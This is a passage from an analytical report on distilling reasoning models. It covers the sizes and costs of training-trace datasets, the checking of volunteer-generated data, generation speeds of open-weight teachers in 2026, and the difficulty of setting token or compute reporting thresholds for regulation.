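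Very small datasets can also have large effects. The best known are s1K and LIMO, which has 817 examples. Both rely on carefully selected hard questions. A 32B student trained on s1K with R1's answers scored 95.4% on MATH-500 and 56.7% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 94.3% and 72.6%. The comparison is rough because the students started from different versions of Qwen, but the extra data seems to have helped only on AIME, the harder test. Even at 16,000 tokens per answer, s1K's answers would have cost $35 at DeepSeek's launch price.

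These students already knew a lot of mathematics from pretraining, and a thousand examples may mainly have taught them to reason at length before answering. The small number is also a little misleading, because s1K's questions were chosen from a pool of 59,000 for which answers had already been collected.

A narrow task may need little data as well. Guha and colleagues used R1 to classify Supreme Court opinions as liberal, conservative or neither, generating five answers for each of 2,000 cases. They kept the roughly 8,300 answers that matched the majority answer for each case and trained a 7B student on them. The student's accuracy rose from 27% to 82%, compared with 74% for R1.

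There is good evidence on the other side, most of it from OpenThoughts. Guha and colleagues trained the same 7B student on several large datasets and on a sample of their own:

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| Sample of OpenThoughts3 | 100,000 | 41.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron Nano data | 1 million | 41.3 | 52.9 | 58.0 |
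| AM team's data | 1.4 million | 28.7 | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| All of OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

The sample beat the AM team's data on two of the three tests with a fourteenth of the examples. But training on the full dataset instead of the sample added 12 points on AIME 2025 and 21 on LiveCodeBench. Science scores barely improved, and scores on some easier tests were close to their ceiling. So more data helps when the recipe stays the same, at least on hard mathematics and programming. Volume is a poor guide to performance mainly when recipes differ, and a regulator comparing two customers would rarely know their recipes.

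The length of the traces matters too. When the team removed words such as "wait" and the accompanying self-correction from 12,000 traces, the average length fell from 11,600 tokens to about 330, and the student's average score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. Because the number of examples stayed the same, this difference would show up in a count of tokens but not in a count of answers.

It is less clear how much more training data helps newer students. Yang and colleagues gave every student the same 5,000 problems, so they didn't measure the effect of adding more. Test scores may exaggerate what distillation achieves. When Guha and colleagues changed details of simple logic puzzles without changing the reasoning required, OpenThinker-32B went from solving one version in almost every attempt to failing another in almost every attempt.

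A law could require a report from anyone who generates more than a billion tokens for training. It would cover Hugging Face's 4.8 billion, OpenThoughts' 14 billion and the AM team's datasets, if anyone were able to report them. It would miss s1K and the legal classifier. Supporters of reporting could reasonably accept those omissions, since the broadest gains in these experiments came from the larger datasets. But the AM team's two 7-billion-token datasets would still appear equal in the reports, even with a lower threshold.

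## SYNTHETIC-1 and SYNTHETIC-2: generation spread over volunteers' machines

Hugging Face generated its traces on one cluster, and OpenThoughts probably used machines at one university for its final dataset. Prime Intellect, an American startup that trains AI models on computers around the world, instead asked the public to contribute machines. Contributors ran DeepSeek-R1 and sent in the results, which Prime Intellect pooled into a dataset, SYNTHETIC-1, in February 2025. A larger project, SYNTHETIC-2, followed that summer.

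Prime Intellect was relying on strangers who could cheat, so it had to know what each machine was doing. As a result, it had better records than most hosting providers would have, even though one might expect generation to be harder to monitor when no single machine does much of the work.

### How SYNTHETIC-1 worked

Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *SYNTHETIC-1* (2025), describes how a machine joined the pool. Prime Intellect's software first sent the machine challenges to confirm that it had the hardware its owner claimed. The software then admitted it and assigned it questions, and the machine generated answers with a package called Genesys.

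At launch, people could not yet use their own hardware, which was to be supported "later on". They could contribute only through Prime Intellect's own platform, so most of the machines were probably rented. R1 ran on servers far more powerful than ordinary home computers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips and enough combined memory (1,128 gigabytes) to hold the whole model.

The questions covered more ground than Hugging Face's mathematics problems:

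| Task | Questions | How Prime Intellect checked the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 777,000 | A program compared the result with a reference |
| Science and technical questions from Stack Exchange | 313,000 | A language model compared the answer with the most upvoted human one |
| Competition programming | 144,000 | A program ran the code on test cases |
| Changes to real software | 70,000 | A language model compared the code with the programmer's actual change |
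| Predicting a program's output | 61,000 | A program looked for an exact match |

The programming questions came from only about 36,000 different problems, which Prime Intellect adapted to four programming languages.

R1 wrote two million responses, according to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025). Prime Intellect capped each response at 12,000 tokens. Fewer than 5% reached the cap, and most of those were wrong because R1 had started repeating itself. About 900,000 responses passed the checks and went into the curated training set. Mathematics answers had to be correct, code had to pass 90% of its tests, and answers graded by a language model had to score at least 90 out of 100. Prime Intellect also published 11,500 pairs of a good and a bad answer to the same question, which developers can use to train a model to prefer the better one.

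The student, SYNTHETIC-1-SFT-7B, started from the same Qwen2.5 model that OpenThoughts used in its experiments. Prime Intellect reports that it clearly beat OpenThinker-7B, which had trained on 114,000 examples, but did worse on Python programming contests. OpenThinker-7B beat a student trained on 17,000 examples. Prime Intellect takes this as evidence that more data makes a better student, but the evidence is weak because the announcement gives no scores and the three datasets differ in more than size. The experiments by Guha and colleagues are a much better test because they compared a large dataset with a sample drawn from it.

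### How much computing the volunteers supplied

Prime Intellect thanks about 20 contributors, mostly by online nicknames, for a total of 60,000 exaFLOP, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. This is probably what the chips could have done at full speed, not what they actually did. R1 could write about 400,000 tokens per response with that much computing, and the limit was 12,000. On that reading, at 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, the contribution comes to:

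6 × 10^22 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP per second = 6 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 17,000 GPU-hours

About 50 chips, or six or seven servers, could have supplied those GPU-hours by running throughout the two weeks between the launch and the release. Hugging Face used two to three times as many GPU-hours to generate fewer than half as many traces, probably because its chips had less memory for answers in progress.

If the responses averaged 6,000 tokens, like R1's answers in OpenThoughts-114k, the total was about 12 billion tokens. DeepSeek would have charged around $26,000 for them at its launch price, and 17,000 GPU-hours would cost about $33,000 at $2 each. A small company could have paid for the whole run, so pooling wasn't necessary to reach this scale, though it spread the cost and attracted attention.

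Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted that R1's release would guarantee the spread of powerful AI, because people could use the model to make training data. In *Import AI 399*, he saw SYNTHETIC-1 as proof (Clark, 2025). The project does show how quickly outsiders could use an open model as a teacher, but it would have shown this without volunteers too, and a 7-billion-parameter student with no published scores is weak evidence of powerful AI.

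### What SYNTHETIC-2 changed

SYNTHETIC-2 had four million traces and a newer teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528. It covered more than 20 kinds of task, including puzzles, unscrambling text and following complicated formatting instructions. Some questions, such as those from Reddit and other public forums, had no automatic check.

Some of the traces came from three smaller open-weight models, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, which, like the teacher, attempted the tasks that a program could check. Their success rates show how hard each task is, which helps developers choose tasks for reinforcement learning.

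Contributors could now bring their own machines, and Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) promised "no waitlist, no permission required, and no cap". The project accepted both AMD and Nvidia chips. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs joined in three days. Of these, 736 (59%) were data-centre chips in eight-GPU servers, 49 with H200s and 43 with H100s. Many of the others were gaming cards.

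To run a large model on small machines, Prime Intellect split it into stages. Each machine runs one stage and sends its result over the internet to the next. The last machine picks a token and sends it back to the first, which starts on the next token. A group of gaming cards could in principle run R1 this way, but holding the parameters alone would take at least 28 cards with 24 gigabytes each. Prime Intellect's published example settings allow R1 to run only on a single server with eight H200s, though the accompanying text also mentions pairs of servers with older chips. So the gaming cards probably worked mostly on the three smaller models.

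### How to trust a stranger's output

Checking that an answer is correct doesn't show which model wrote it. A contributor could save money by running a small model and claiming that the text came from R1. For SYNTHETIC-1, Prime Intellect seems to have relied on checking the hardware and the answers. For later projects, it used a method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) designed to detect this kind of substitution.

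A model computes a long list of internal numbers for every token. With TOPLOC, the contributor's machine condenses some of these numbers into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens and submits it with the text. A validator runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting numbers with the fingerprint. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. The comparison allows small deviations because different chips round numbers slightly differently. In tests by Ong and colleagues, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision with 100% accuracy.

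A dishonest contributor could still have a small model write the text and then run it through the large model only to produce the fingerprint. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this, used that spring when volunteers' machines generated text for the reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-parameter model. A model usually picks tokens to which it gives a high probability. If another model wrote the text, the large model gives an unusual number of the tokens a probability near zero, and the validators looked for that pattern. A formula also assigned the questions, so nobody could pick the easy ones.

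SYNTHETIC-2 used a stricter check, the second version of TOPLOC. Models choose each token partly at random, and this version makes the random numbers reproducible, so a validator can estimate whether the right model would have chosen the same tokens. If a group of machines submits a bad result, the validator checks the stages one by one to find the first faulty machine, which loses its reward.

Verifying a text typically took about a twenty-fifth of the work of generating it again. Prime Intellect penalized contributors 37 times in four million traces. It reports this as the false positive rate, which suggests that it considers all 37 penalties mistaken. If so, TOPLOC caught no cheats in this run, and the figure doesn't show how many it missed.

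A regulator could use the same method to check a sample of what a company reports, using a small fraction of the compute needed to generate it. But the method only works on text that somebody hands over, so it couldn't find undeclared generation.

### Who could have reported the generation

The coordinator is the best candidate to report the generation. Prime Intellect says that its system tracked every active machine and the work it submitted. Jaghouar and colleagues give the fullest account of such records, from a project that ran between the two datasets and used the same family of software. In that project, a central service stored each machine's hardware details and internet address, and machines sent regular signals to show they were still running. A shared ledger recorded their contributions. The machines uploaded the finished text to a common store, where validators examined it.

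Prime Intellect therefore had the traces and could count their tokens exactly. It also knew which models had written them and, unlike an ordinary hosting provider, what they were for, because it had chosen the questions to make training data. It may not have known who all the contributors were. Its guide for people with their own hardware gives an example in which a machine puts down a deposit of 200 digital tokens and waits for approval, but the example includes no check of the owner's identity.

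Whether Prime Intellect counts as a hosting provider is less clear. In one sense it was the customer, since contributors supplied the computing it needed, and the software registers each contributor as a "provider". But people without hardware could choose a "fully managed" option, renting GPUs through Prime Intellect and contributing them to the run. For those machines, the company was a hosting provider in the ordinary sense.

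A law that applied only to companies renting out computing might therefore cover part of the run but miss the machines that people supplied themselves. Lawmakers could easily word the duty to cover anyone who assigns generation to other people's machines and collects the output, whether or not anyone is paid.

Requiring each contributor to report would work much worse. If the work had been divided evenly, an eight-chip server would have produced about 26,000 of SYNTHETIC-2's traces. Even at 10,000 tokens each, that is about 260 million tokens, well below a threshold of a billion. Lowering the threshold would cover hobbyists in many countries and count some tokens several times, because all the machines in a group work on the same text. A contributor whose machine held a middle stage would see only numbers passing through, not text. Contributors could mainly help by confirming their identity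 and location if a regulator asked.

Companies that rented out the machines know their customers better, since they need to be paid. At least one cloud company, Lambda, appears in the acknowledgements for SYNTHETIC-1, and most of the large servers in SYNTHETIC-2 were probably in data centres. But an eight-chip server can supply at most 576 GPU-hours over three days, which is a small, routine rental that rules for large clusters would miss. Rental records could still help check a coordinator's report, for example by showing that contributors had rented far more machines than the report listed.

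A reporting duty could have covered most of what matters about these projects if it had applied to Prime Intellect, but it would be harder to apply to a pool that no company runs. Jaghouar and colleagues describe their central services as a weakness because the whole system depends on them, and planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer design in which machines find each other directly. This would remove some of the records, but somebody would still have to choose the questions and gather the answers into a dataset, and that person could count the tokens. The regulator's difficulty would be finding that person, who might be anonymous or in a country with no such duty.

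A pool that is open to strangers is easy to find because it has to advertise, and a regulator could join with a rented server and see some of the tasks. A few companies that trust each other could share their machines without having to advertise, check fingerprints or keep a ledger. A regulator would then have about as little evidence as if Hugging Face had run R1 on its own cluster and published nothing.

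### Pooled generation in 2026

No public project in 2026 seems to have used volunteers' machines to generate teacher data on the scale of SYNTHETIC-2. The company Gensyn had run a public network for reinforcement learning but moved it to an archive of old products. According to Gensyn's documentation in late 2026, no official groups were running.

Some related work continued with *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), which describes a system in which outside contributors generate answers for reinforcement learning and validators check fingerprints much like TOPLOC's. Its tests used 7-billion-parameter models and fairly small sets of mathematics and programming problems. The model being trained generated the answers, so there was no separate teacher. In November, *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) presented another peer-to-peer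 system for running models.

The largest pooled projects trained models instead of generating data. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of different GPUs in June, and that another network had trained a 72-billion-parameter model earlier in the year. Jake Brukhman, who wrote the article, invests in such companies and is optimistic about them. Still, generation is easier to spread out than training, so a network that can train a model across thousands of GPUs could probably generate teacher data too.

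A much larger open project was awarded time on a single public supercomputer. *LAIONsynthscale*, a notice from EuroHPC JU, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, lists an award of 4.56 million node-hours over 12 months from March 2026. The hours are for LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets, to generate synthetic training data. A node is a server that usually holds several chips, but even at one chip per node, the award is about 50 times the most that SYNTHETIC-2's GPUs could have supplied in three days. A reporting duty could apply to the supercomputer's operator, which already has to approve the project and track its hours.

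## Open teachers in 2026: how much generation private hardware now allows

A single server can now generate a large reasoning dataset, which used to take a cluster. In late 2026, a server with eight new chips can probably generate as much text in two or three days as DeepSeek-R1 generated for all of Open R1. The open models that could serve as teachers are also much stronger than R1.

### The teachers and the hardware they need

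The largest open-weight models come from Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world. Both versions have 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Like R1, they use only some of their parameters for each token, about 104 billion in K3.1 Pro according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026).

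The table compares K3 with some other open models. Storage assumes about four bits per parameter, a common format for running large models.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Storage | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 8 Nvidia B300s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | Part of a 72-chip GB200 rack |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 594 GB | 8 Nvidia H200s |
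| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 372 GB | 8 Nvidia B200s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 117 billion | 59 GB | One 80 GB chip |

K3 is the hardest to run. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips, and warns that the model barely fits on a B300 server. The B200, a slightly older chip, has less memory, so K3 needs at least 16 of them. Nvidia's instructions for the still older H200 use 32 chips across four servers. Hugging Face also needed four servers to run R1 at a reasonable speed in early 2025, so without newer hardware, running the best open teacher still takes about as many servers as it did then. A new eight-chip server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a company or a university.

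The other models are easier to run. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, explains how to run a trillion-parameter model on one H200 server. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, from a firm that tests AI chips, describes GLM-5 running on one B200 server. GPT-OSS-120B, which has 117 billion parameters (MLCommons, 2026), needs only one chip, though it did badly as a teacher in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

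More large models may follow. In July, Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The difference in score was about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at three months.

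The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, when the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The lag was also about seven months on a test of reading furniture assembly photos. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber in August.

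Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones, but by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not. The lag on the secret tests is probably the better guide to how a model will do on new work.

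Rankings of K3 and K3.1 Pro vary just as much. In July, K3 came third on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). On Agent Arena, which estimates how well models do in real users' sessions, K3.1 Pro was the best open model but only 13th overall.

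So the lag ranges from almost nothing to ten months, depending on the task. These comparisons use closed models that outsiders can test. The lag would be longer if companies are keeping stronger models for themselves.

An open teacher in 2026 can nonetheless teach skills that R1 barely had. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) states that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The claim about R1 is exaggerated, but open models have become more capable of such work. It is less certain how well the newest models teach, since strong test scores have been an unreliable sign of a good teacher.

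### How fast current chips generate

R1 happens to be one of the standard models in MLPerf, a set of speed tests that chip makers and cloud companies use to compare hardware. Its scores can therefore go next to the speed of Hugging Face's run:

| Hardware | Date | R1's tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H100, in the Open R1 run | Early 2025 | 25–42 |
| H200 | September 2025 | 1,253 |
| GB200 | September 2025 | 4,024 |
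| GB300 | September 2025 | 5,842 |
| GB300, with better software | April 2026 | 9,821 |

The September figures come from Nvidia, which notes that MLCommons, the body behind MLPerf, had not verified the H200 figure. Nvidia also published the April figure. It doesn't say whether the count includes question tokens, but this should make little difference because R1's answers are much longer than most questions.

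GB200s and GB300s come in racks of 72 chips, which few small organizations own. But chips in an ordinary eight-chip server are each nearly as fast. Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* gives a result of 76,347 tokens per second, probably for a server with eight B300s, which would be about 9,500 per chip. That is 230 to 380 times the per-chip speed of the Open R1 run.

Most of this improvement didn't require new chips. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, yet in the test it was 30 to 50 times as fast as Hugging Face's H100s had been. Hugging Face generated only a few answers at a time, with software that was new to R1. Newer chips and further software improvements account for the remaining factor of seven or eight. H100s owned since early 2025 could now probably generate many times as much text as they did then.

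A dataset maker can also get more text from each chip than a chatbot company can. Chips generate the most text when they work on many answers at once, but each answer then appears more slowly. In one test of GLM-5 by SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the total output per chip from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Chatbot users won't wait long for a reply, but a developer who wants a finished dataset by next week can let every answer take an hour.

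R1 is old, but its speed is still a fair guide to that of some current models. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that GLM-5 uses about 42 billion parameters per token, close to R1's 37 billion. K3.1 Pro uses almost three times as many as R1, so it should be at most about a third as fast on the same chips. It may be slower still on a single server, where its parameters leave little memory for answers in progress.

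Some published speeds are much higher but measure little generation. SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 88,840 tokens per second per GB300 chip in a test that replays coding-agent sessions. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and the server has most of that text stored from the step before. Nearly all the tokens in the figure come from this history rather than from newly generated text. A law that required companies to report tokens would have to specify which tokens to count. Otherwise, the same job could look dozens of times larger at one company than at another.

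### What a cluster or a server could generate in a month

The number of tokens is a simple product:

tokens = number of chips × tokens per second per chip × seconds

The table gives the results for 512 chips, the number Hugging Face used for Open R1, and for a single server. It assumes the chips would run R1 without a break for a 30-day month, or 2.59 million seconds.

| Speed | 512 chips | 8 chips |
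|---|---|---|
| Open R1's in early 2025 | 33–55 billion | 0.5–0.9 billion |
| H200 in MLPerf | 1.7 trillion | 26 billion |
| B300 in MLPerf | 12.7 trillion | 198 billion |
| One third of the B300's speed | 4.2 trillion | 66 billion |

The last row is the most realistic. Companies tune their machines carefully for MLPerf, and an ordinary user will lose time to very long answers, restarts and crashes. A third of the B300's speed is also about the most to expect from K3.1 Pro if the chips run it as efficiently as R1. These are rough estimates, but an error of two or three times in either direction wouldn't change much, because the datasets that have mattered so far are small by comparison:

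| Dataset | Tokens | Time on 8 chips | Time on 512 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open R1's traces | 4.8 billion | 2.2 days | 49 minutes |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 14 billion | 6.4 days | 2.4 hours |
| Z.ai's reasoning data for GLM-4.5 | 500 billion | 7.5 months | 3.6 days |

The figure for GLM-4.5 comes from Hugging Face's guide to synthetic data and describes text that Z.ai used partway through training. This dataset is the only one here that a single server couldn't produce in reasonable time.

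For anyone with a modern server, generating the text of a reasoning dataset is now easier than finding good questions and testing recipes, which took OpenThoughts more than a thousand experiments. Data for training agents takes longer to generate because the model has to wait for programs to run and read long histories. The median input in SemiAnalysis's coding-agent test is 140,000 tokens, and a server would produce far fewer finished traces of this kind than answers to mathematics problems.

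These speeds make it difficult for a regulator to set a reporting threshold. One server would generate a billion tokens in about 11 hours, so a threshold at that level would apply to almost everyone who owns and heavily uses one, including companies that only run a chatbot for their staff. A much higher threshold, say a trillion tokens a month, would exclude nearly all single servers, but also every reasoning dataset in the table. Thresholds in FLOP do no better, because generating 4.2 trillion tokens with R1 on 512 chips would take 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

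Private generation has also become cheaper relative to buying from a provider. In early 2025, running R1 on rented chips cost six to ten times as much as buying the same text from DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* estimates the cost of a GB300 at $2.65 per hour. At a third of the chip's MLPerf speed, a million tokens from R1 would cost about 22 cents, and all of Open R1's traces about $1,100. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists a price of 40 cents per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer model of R1's size, or about $1,900 for the same amount of text. The hourly cost assumes a large and efficient owner, and a small one would pay more. Even so, developers no longer have a strong financial reason to use a provider, and those with idle chips would save money by using them instead.

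### The largest published datasets

Nvidia has published some of the largest reasoning datasets and hardly needed anyone else's chips to make them. Its OpenMathReasoning, from April 2025, has 3.2 million long solutions to 540,000 mathematics problems, written by R1 and QwQ-32B. At 6,000 tokens each, the solutions would come to about 19 billion tokens. OpenCodeReasoning, from the same month, has about 735,000 of R1's solutions to some 28,000 programming problems. Later that year, Nvidia released a much larger collection for its Nemotron models. An updated R1 answered most of its roughly 25 million examples. Even at 3,000 tokens per example, the collection would come to 75 billion tokens, roughly what one B300 server could now write in five weeks.

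The biggest volumes of generated text are in pretraining, where developers use models to rewrite ordinary web pages. Nvidia generated about two trillion tokens this way for the Nemotron-CC dataset. Hugging Face followed in 2026 with FinePhrase, described in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). It has 486 billion tokens, about a hundred times as many as the Open R1 run. The experiments that led to FinePhrase produced more than a trillion tokens.

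Hugging Face used 14,700 GPU-hours for FinePhrase, compared with at least 32,000 for Open R1. With 100 H100s, FinePhrase would take about six days. The generator, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a laptop. It turned each web page into a mathematics problem, a table, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, at 9,200 tokens per second per chip.

Niklaus and colleagues chose such a small model because larger ones didn't help. They trained students on half web text and half rewritten text, then averaged their scores on 12 tests. A student with 1.2 billion parameters scored 15.3 when the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 did the rewriting and 14.8 when the 27-billion version did. For a student with 6.2 billion parameters, the 12-billion version worked best, but it beat the 1-billion version by only 0.2 points. Rewriting models with fewer than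 a billion parameters did worse, and one complicated style of rewriting worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model.

The choice of style mattered more. Rewriting pages as tables gave a score of 17.2 in the final dataset, against 13.8 for the best collection of ordinary web text. Variety also seems to have helped. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed the instructions for mathematics problems more faithfully than SmolLM2, but 76% of its outputs began in exactly the same way, and student models learned less from them.

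These students were small and trained on only 21 billion tokens, so the results may not hold for the largest models. They still show that token counts are a poor measure of how much skill passes from a strong model to a weak one. If generation had to be reported by volume, FinePhrase would look a hundred times as important as Open R1, although its generator had few skills to pass on and mostly reorganized information already on the web.

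Another company made a similar dataset, REWIRE, much less efficiently. REWIRE has 400 billion tokens and took about 352,000 GPU-hours because the company used Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. A regulator who counted GPU-hours would have measured REWIRE as 24 times as large as FinePhrase, while one who counted tokens would have measured it as slightly smaller.

### AI chips outside the big cloud companies

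The large cloud companies probably own most of the world's AI chips. The number that others own is hard to establish, because chip makers don't publish customer lists and many owners buy their servers through other firms.

Even a small remainder could matter. Nvidia sells data-centre chips by the million. If someone else owned 1% of just one million, they would have 10,000 chips, enough for about 20 clusters of 512 chips or 1,250 eight-chip servers. Known owners include public computing centres such as those in Texas and Bulgaria. A reporting duty that covered only sales to customers would also miss what companies such as Google and Meta generate on their own chips to train their own models.

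Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming card match the best models from at most a year earlier. Yang and colleagues found that some of these small models are also good teachers. Gaming cards are far slower than data-centre chips, but there are many more of them, and nobody expects their owners to report anything.

### Whether lagging teachers matter

Private hardware can generate enough text to train a student. Some people doubt that this matters. They argue that a leading company gains little from K3's or GLM-5.3's answers because its own models are better than any open one, and that a weaker developer who wants K3's abilities can download K3 without generating anything. On this view, releasing the weights spreads the capability, and the text people later generate with them adds very little.

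The argument is strong as long as students perform worse than their teachers, which they usually do. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, even the best student scored well below its teachers in mathematics. Distilling such a student makes the teacher's skills cheaper to use but does not create new ones.

There are exceptions in narrow fields. Hugging Face's 32B student beat R1 at olympiad programming, and the OpenThoughts team's legal classifier was more accurate than its teacher, R1. Filtering probably explains part of this, because a teacher that is right in one attempt out of three can still supply a dataset of only correct answers. FinePhrase is a different kind of exception, in which a generator with 1 billion parameters improved students six times its size. Most of what those students learned came from the web pages, so the generator's own knowledge did not limit them.

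The stronger reply to the doubters is that a developer can distil an open teacher to get a good student, then improve it by reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made from K3 with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, gives some idea of how far the second step can go. According to 问舟, K3 was 0.9% better than average on Agent Arena, and K3.1 Pro, released about three months later, was 5.1% better. Moonshot also changed part of the model's design, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain, and few developers have Moonshot's skills. But K3's weights were public throughout, so another well-equipped lab could have tried the same thing.

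Lee and colleagues stopped eight small reasoning models partway through hard problems and tried two kinds of help. Telling the model to check its work helped mainly when it could already reach the right answer on some attempts. When it never could, a relevant hint from the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro helped far more. Such cases were more common in science than in mathematics, because science questions depend more on knowing particular facts. The results suggest that a small student will have trouble reasoning its way past a gap in its knowledge, though the experiment tested extra thinking and not reinforcement learning, which can change what a model is able to do.

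Lee and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to query larger DeepSeek models when it got stuck. The share of hard problems that it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21% to 46%, compared with 42% for a model more than three times its size. It relied on the larger models while solving the problems, so the result doesn't show a student overtaking its teacher on its own.

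On present evidence, an open teacher is unlikely to help anyone overtake the leading companies in general ability. It can help a capable lab stay a few months behind them at much lower cost, and it can produce specialists that are better than the teacher at one task. For some purposes, a model that is a few months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. The release of GLM-5.3 is the first concern here, because the model can do this without being distilled into a student. Distillation adds to the problem mainly when it moves such a skill into a model that runs on a gaming PC, where no data centre operator can observe its use.

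The answer also depends on what a regulator wants to know. If the aim is to learn when a leading company is about to build a much stronger model, the company's own generation matters far more than anything made with an open teacher. But a treaty that limits how capable AI may become anywhere would also have to account for open teachers. Open models lag by four months or ten only because the closed models keep improving. If a treaty stopped the leading companies, open models could catch up, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning on private hardware would be one way to go further. China might also stop releasing its strongest models, as one researcher suggested to Shen (2026). The lag would then grow, but people could still use the weights already on their machines as teachers.

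## On-policy distillation: teaching that leaves no dataset to count

For each dataset discussed so far, a teacher or another generator wrote the text, so whoever ran the model could have counted the tokens. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, token by token. The teacher can therefore use a lot of compute while generating almost no text. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers used the method.

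### How a teacher scores an answer

*On-Policy Distillation*, a guide published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the steps. The student answers a question, and the training program records the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote. The teacher then computes its own probability for each token in the answer. The program adjusts the student's parameters to make a token more likely if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower. The updated student then answers the next batch of questions.

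As in Prime Intellect's checks, reading a finished answer takes much less work than writing one. *OmniOPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it takes roughly a tenth as much work per token.

The main advantage over stored traces is that the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. Stored traces contain only situations the teacher reached, so a student that makes an early mistake may end up in a situation its training never covered. Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own answers, but it usually gives one score for a whole answer, while on-policy distillation scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a small model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of thought and barely penalized the wrong final answer, which was predictable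 from the text before it.

### The loss, worked on one token

The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *DIAL-OPD* (2026) adds up over every position in the student's answer. It measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they are identical. At one position:

reverse KL = sum over all possible tokens of: student's probability × ln(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

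Reverse KL is weighted by the student's probabilities, and forward KL by the teacher's. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that reverse KL penalizes a student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, but not for leaving out good alternatives.

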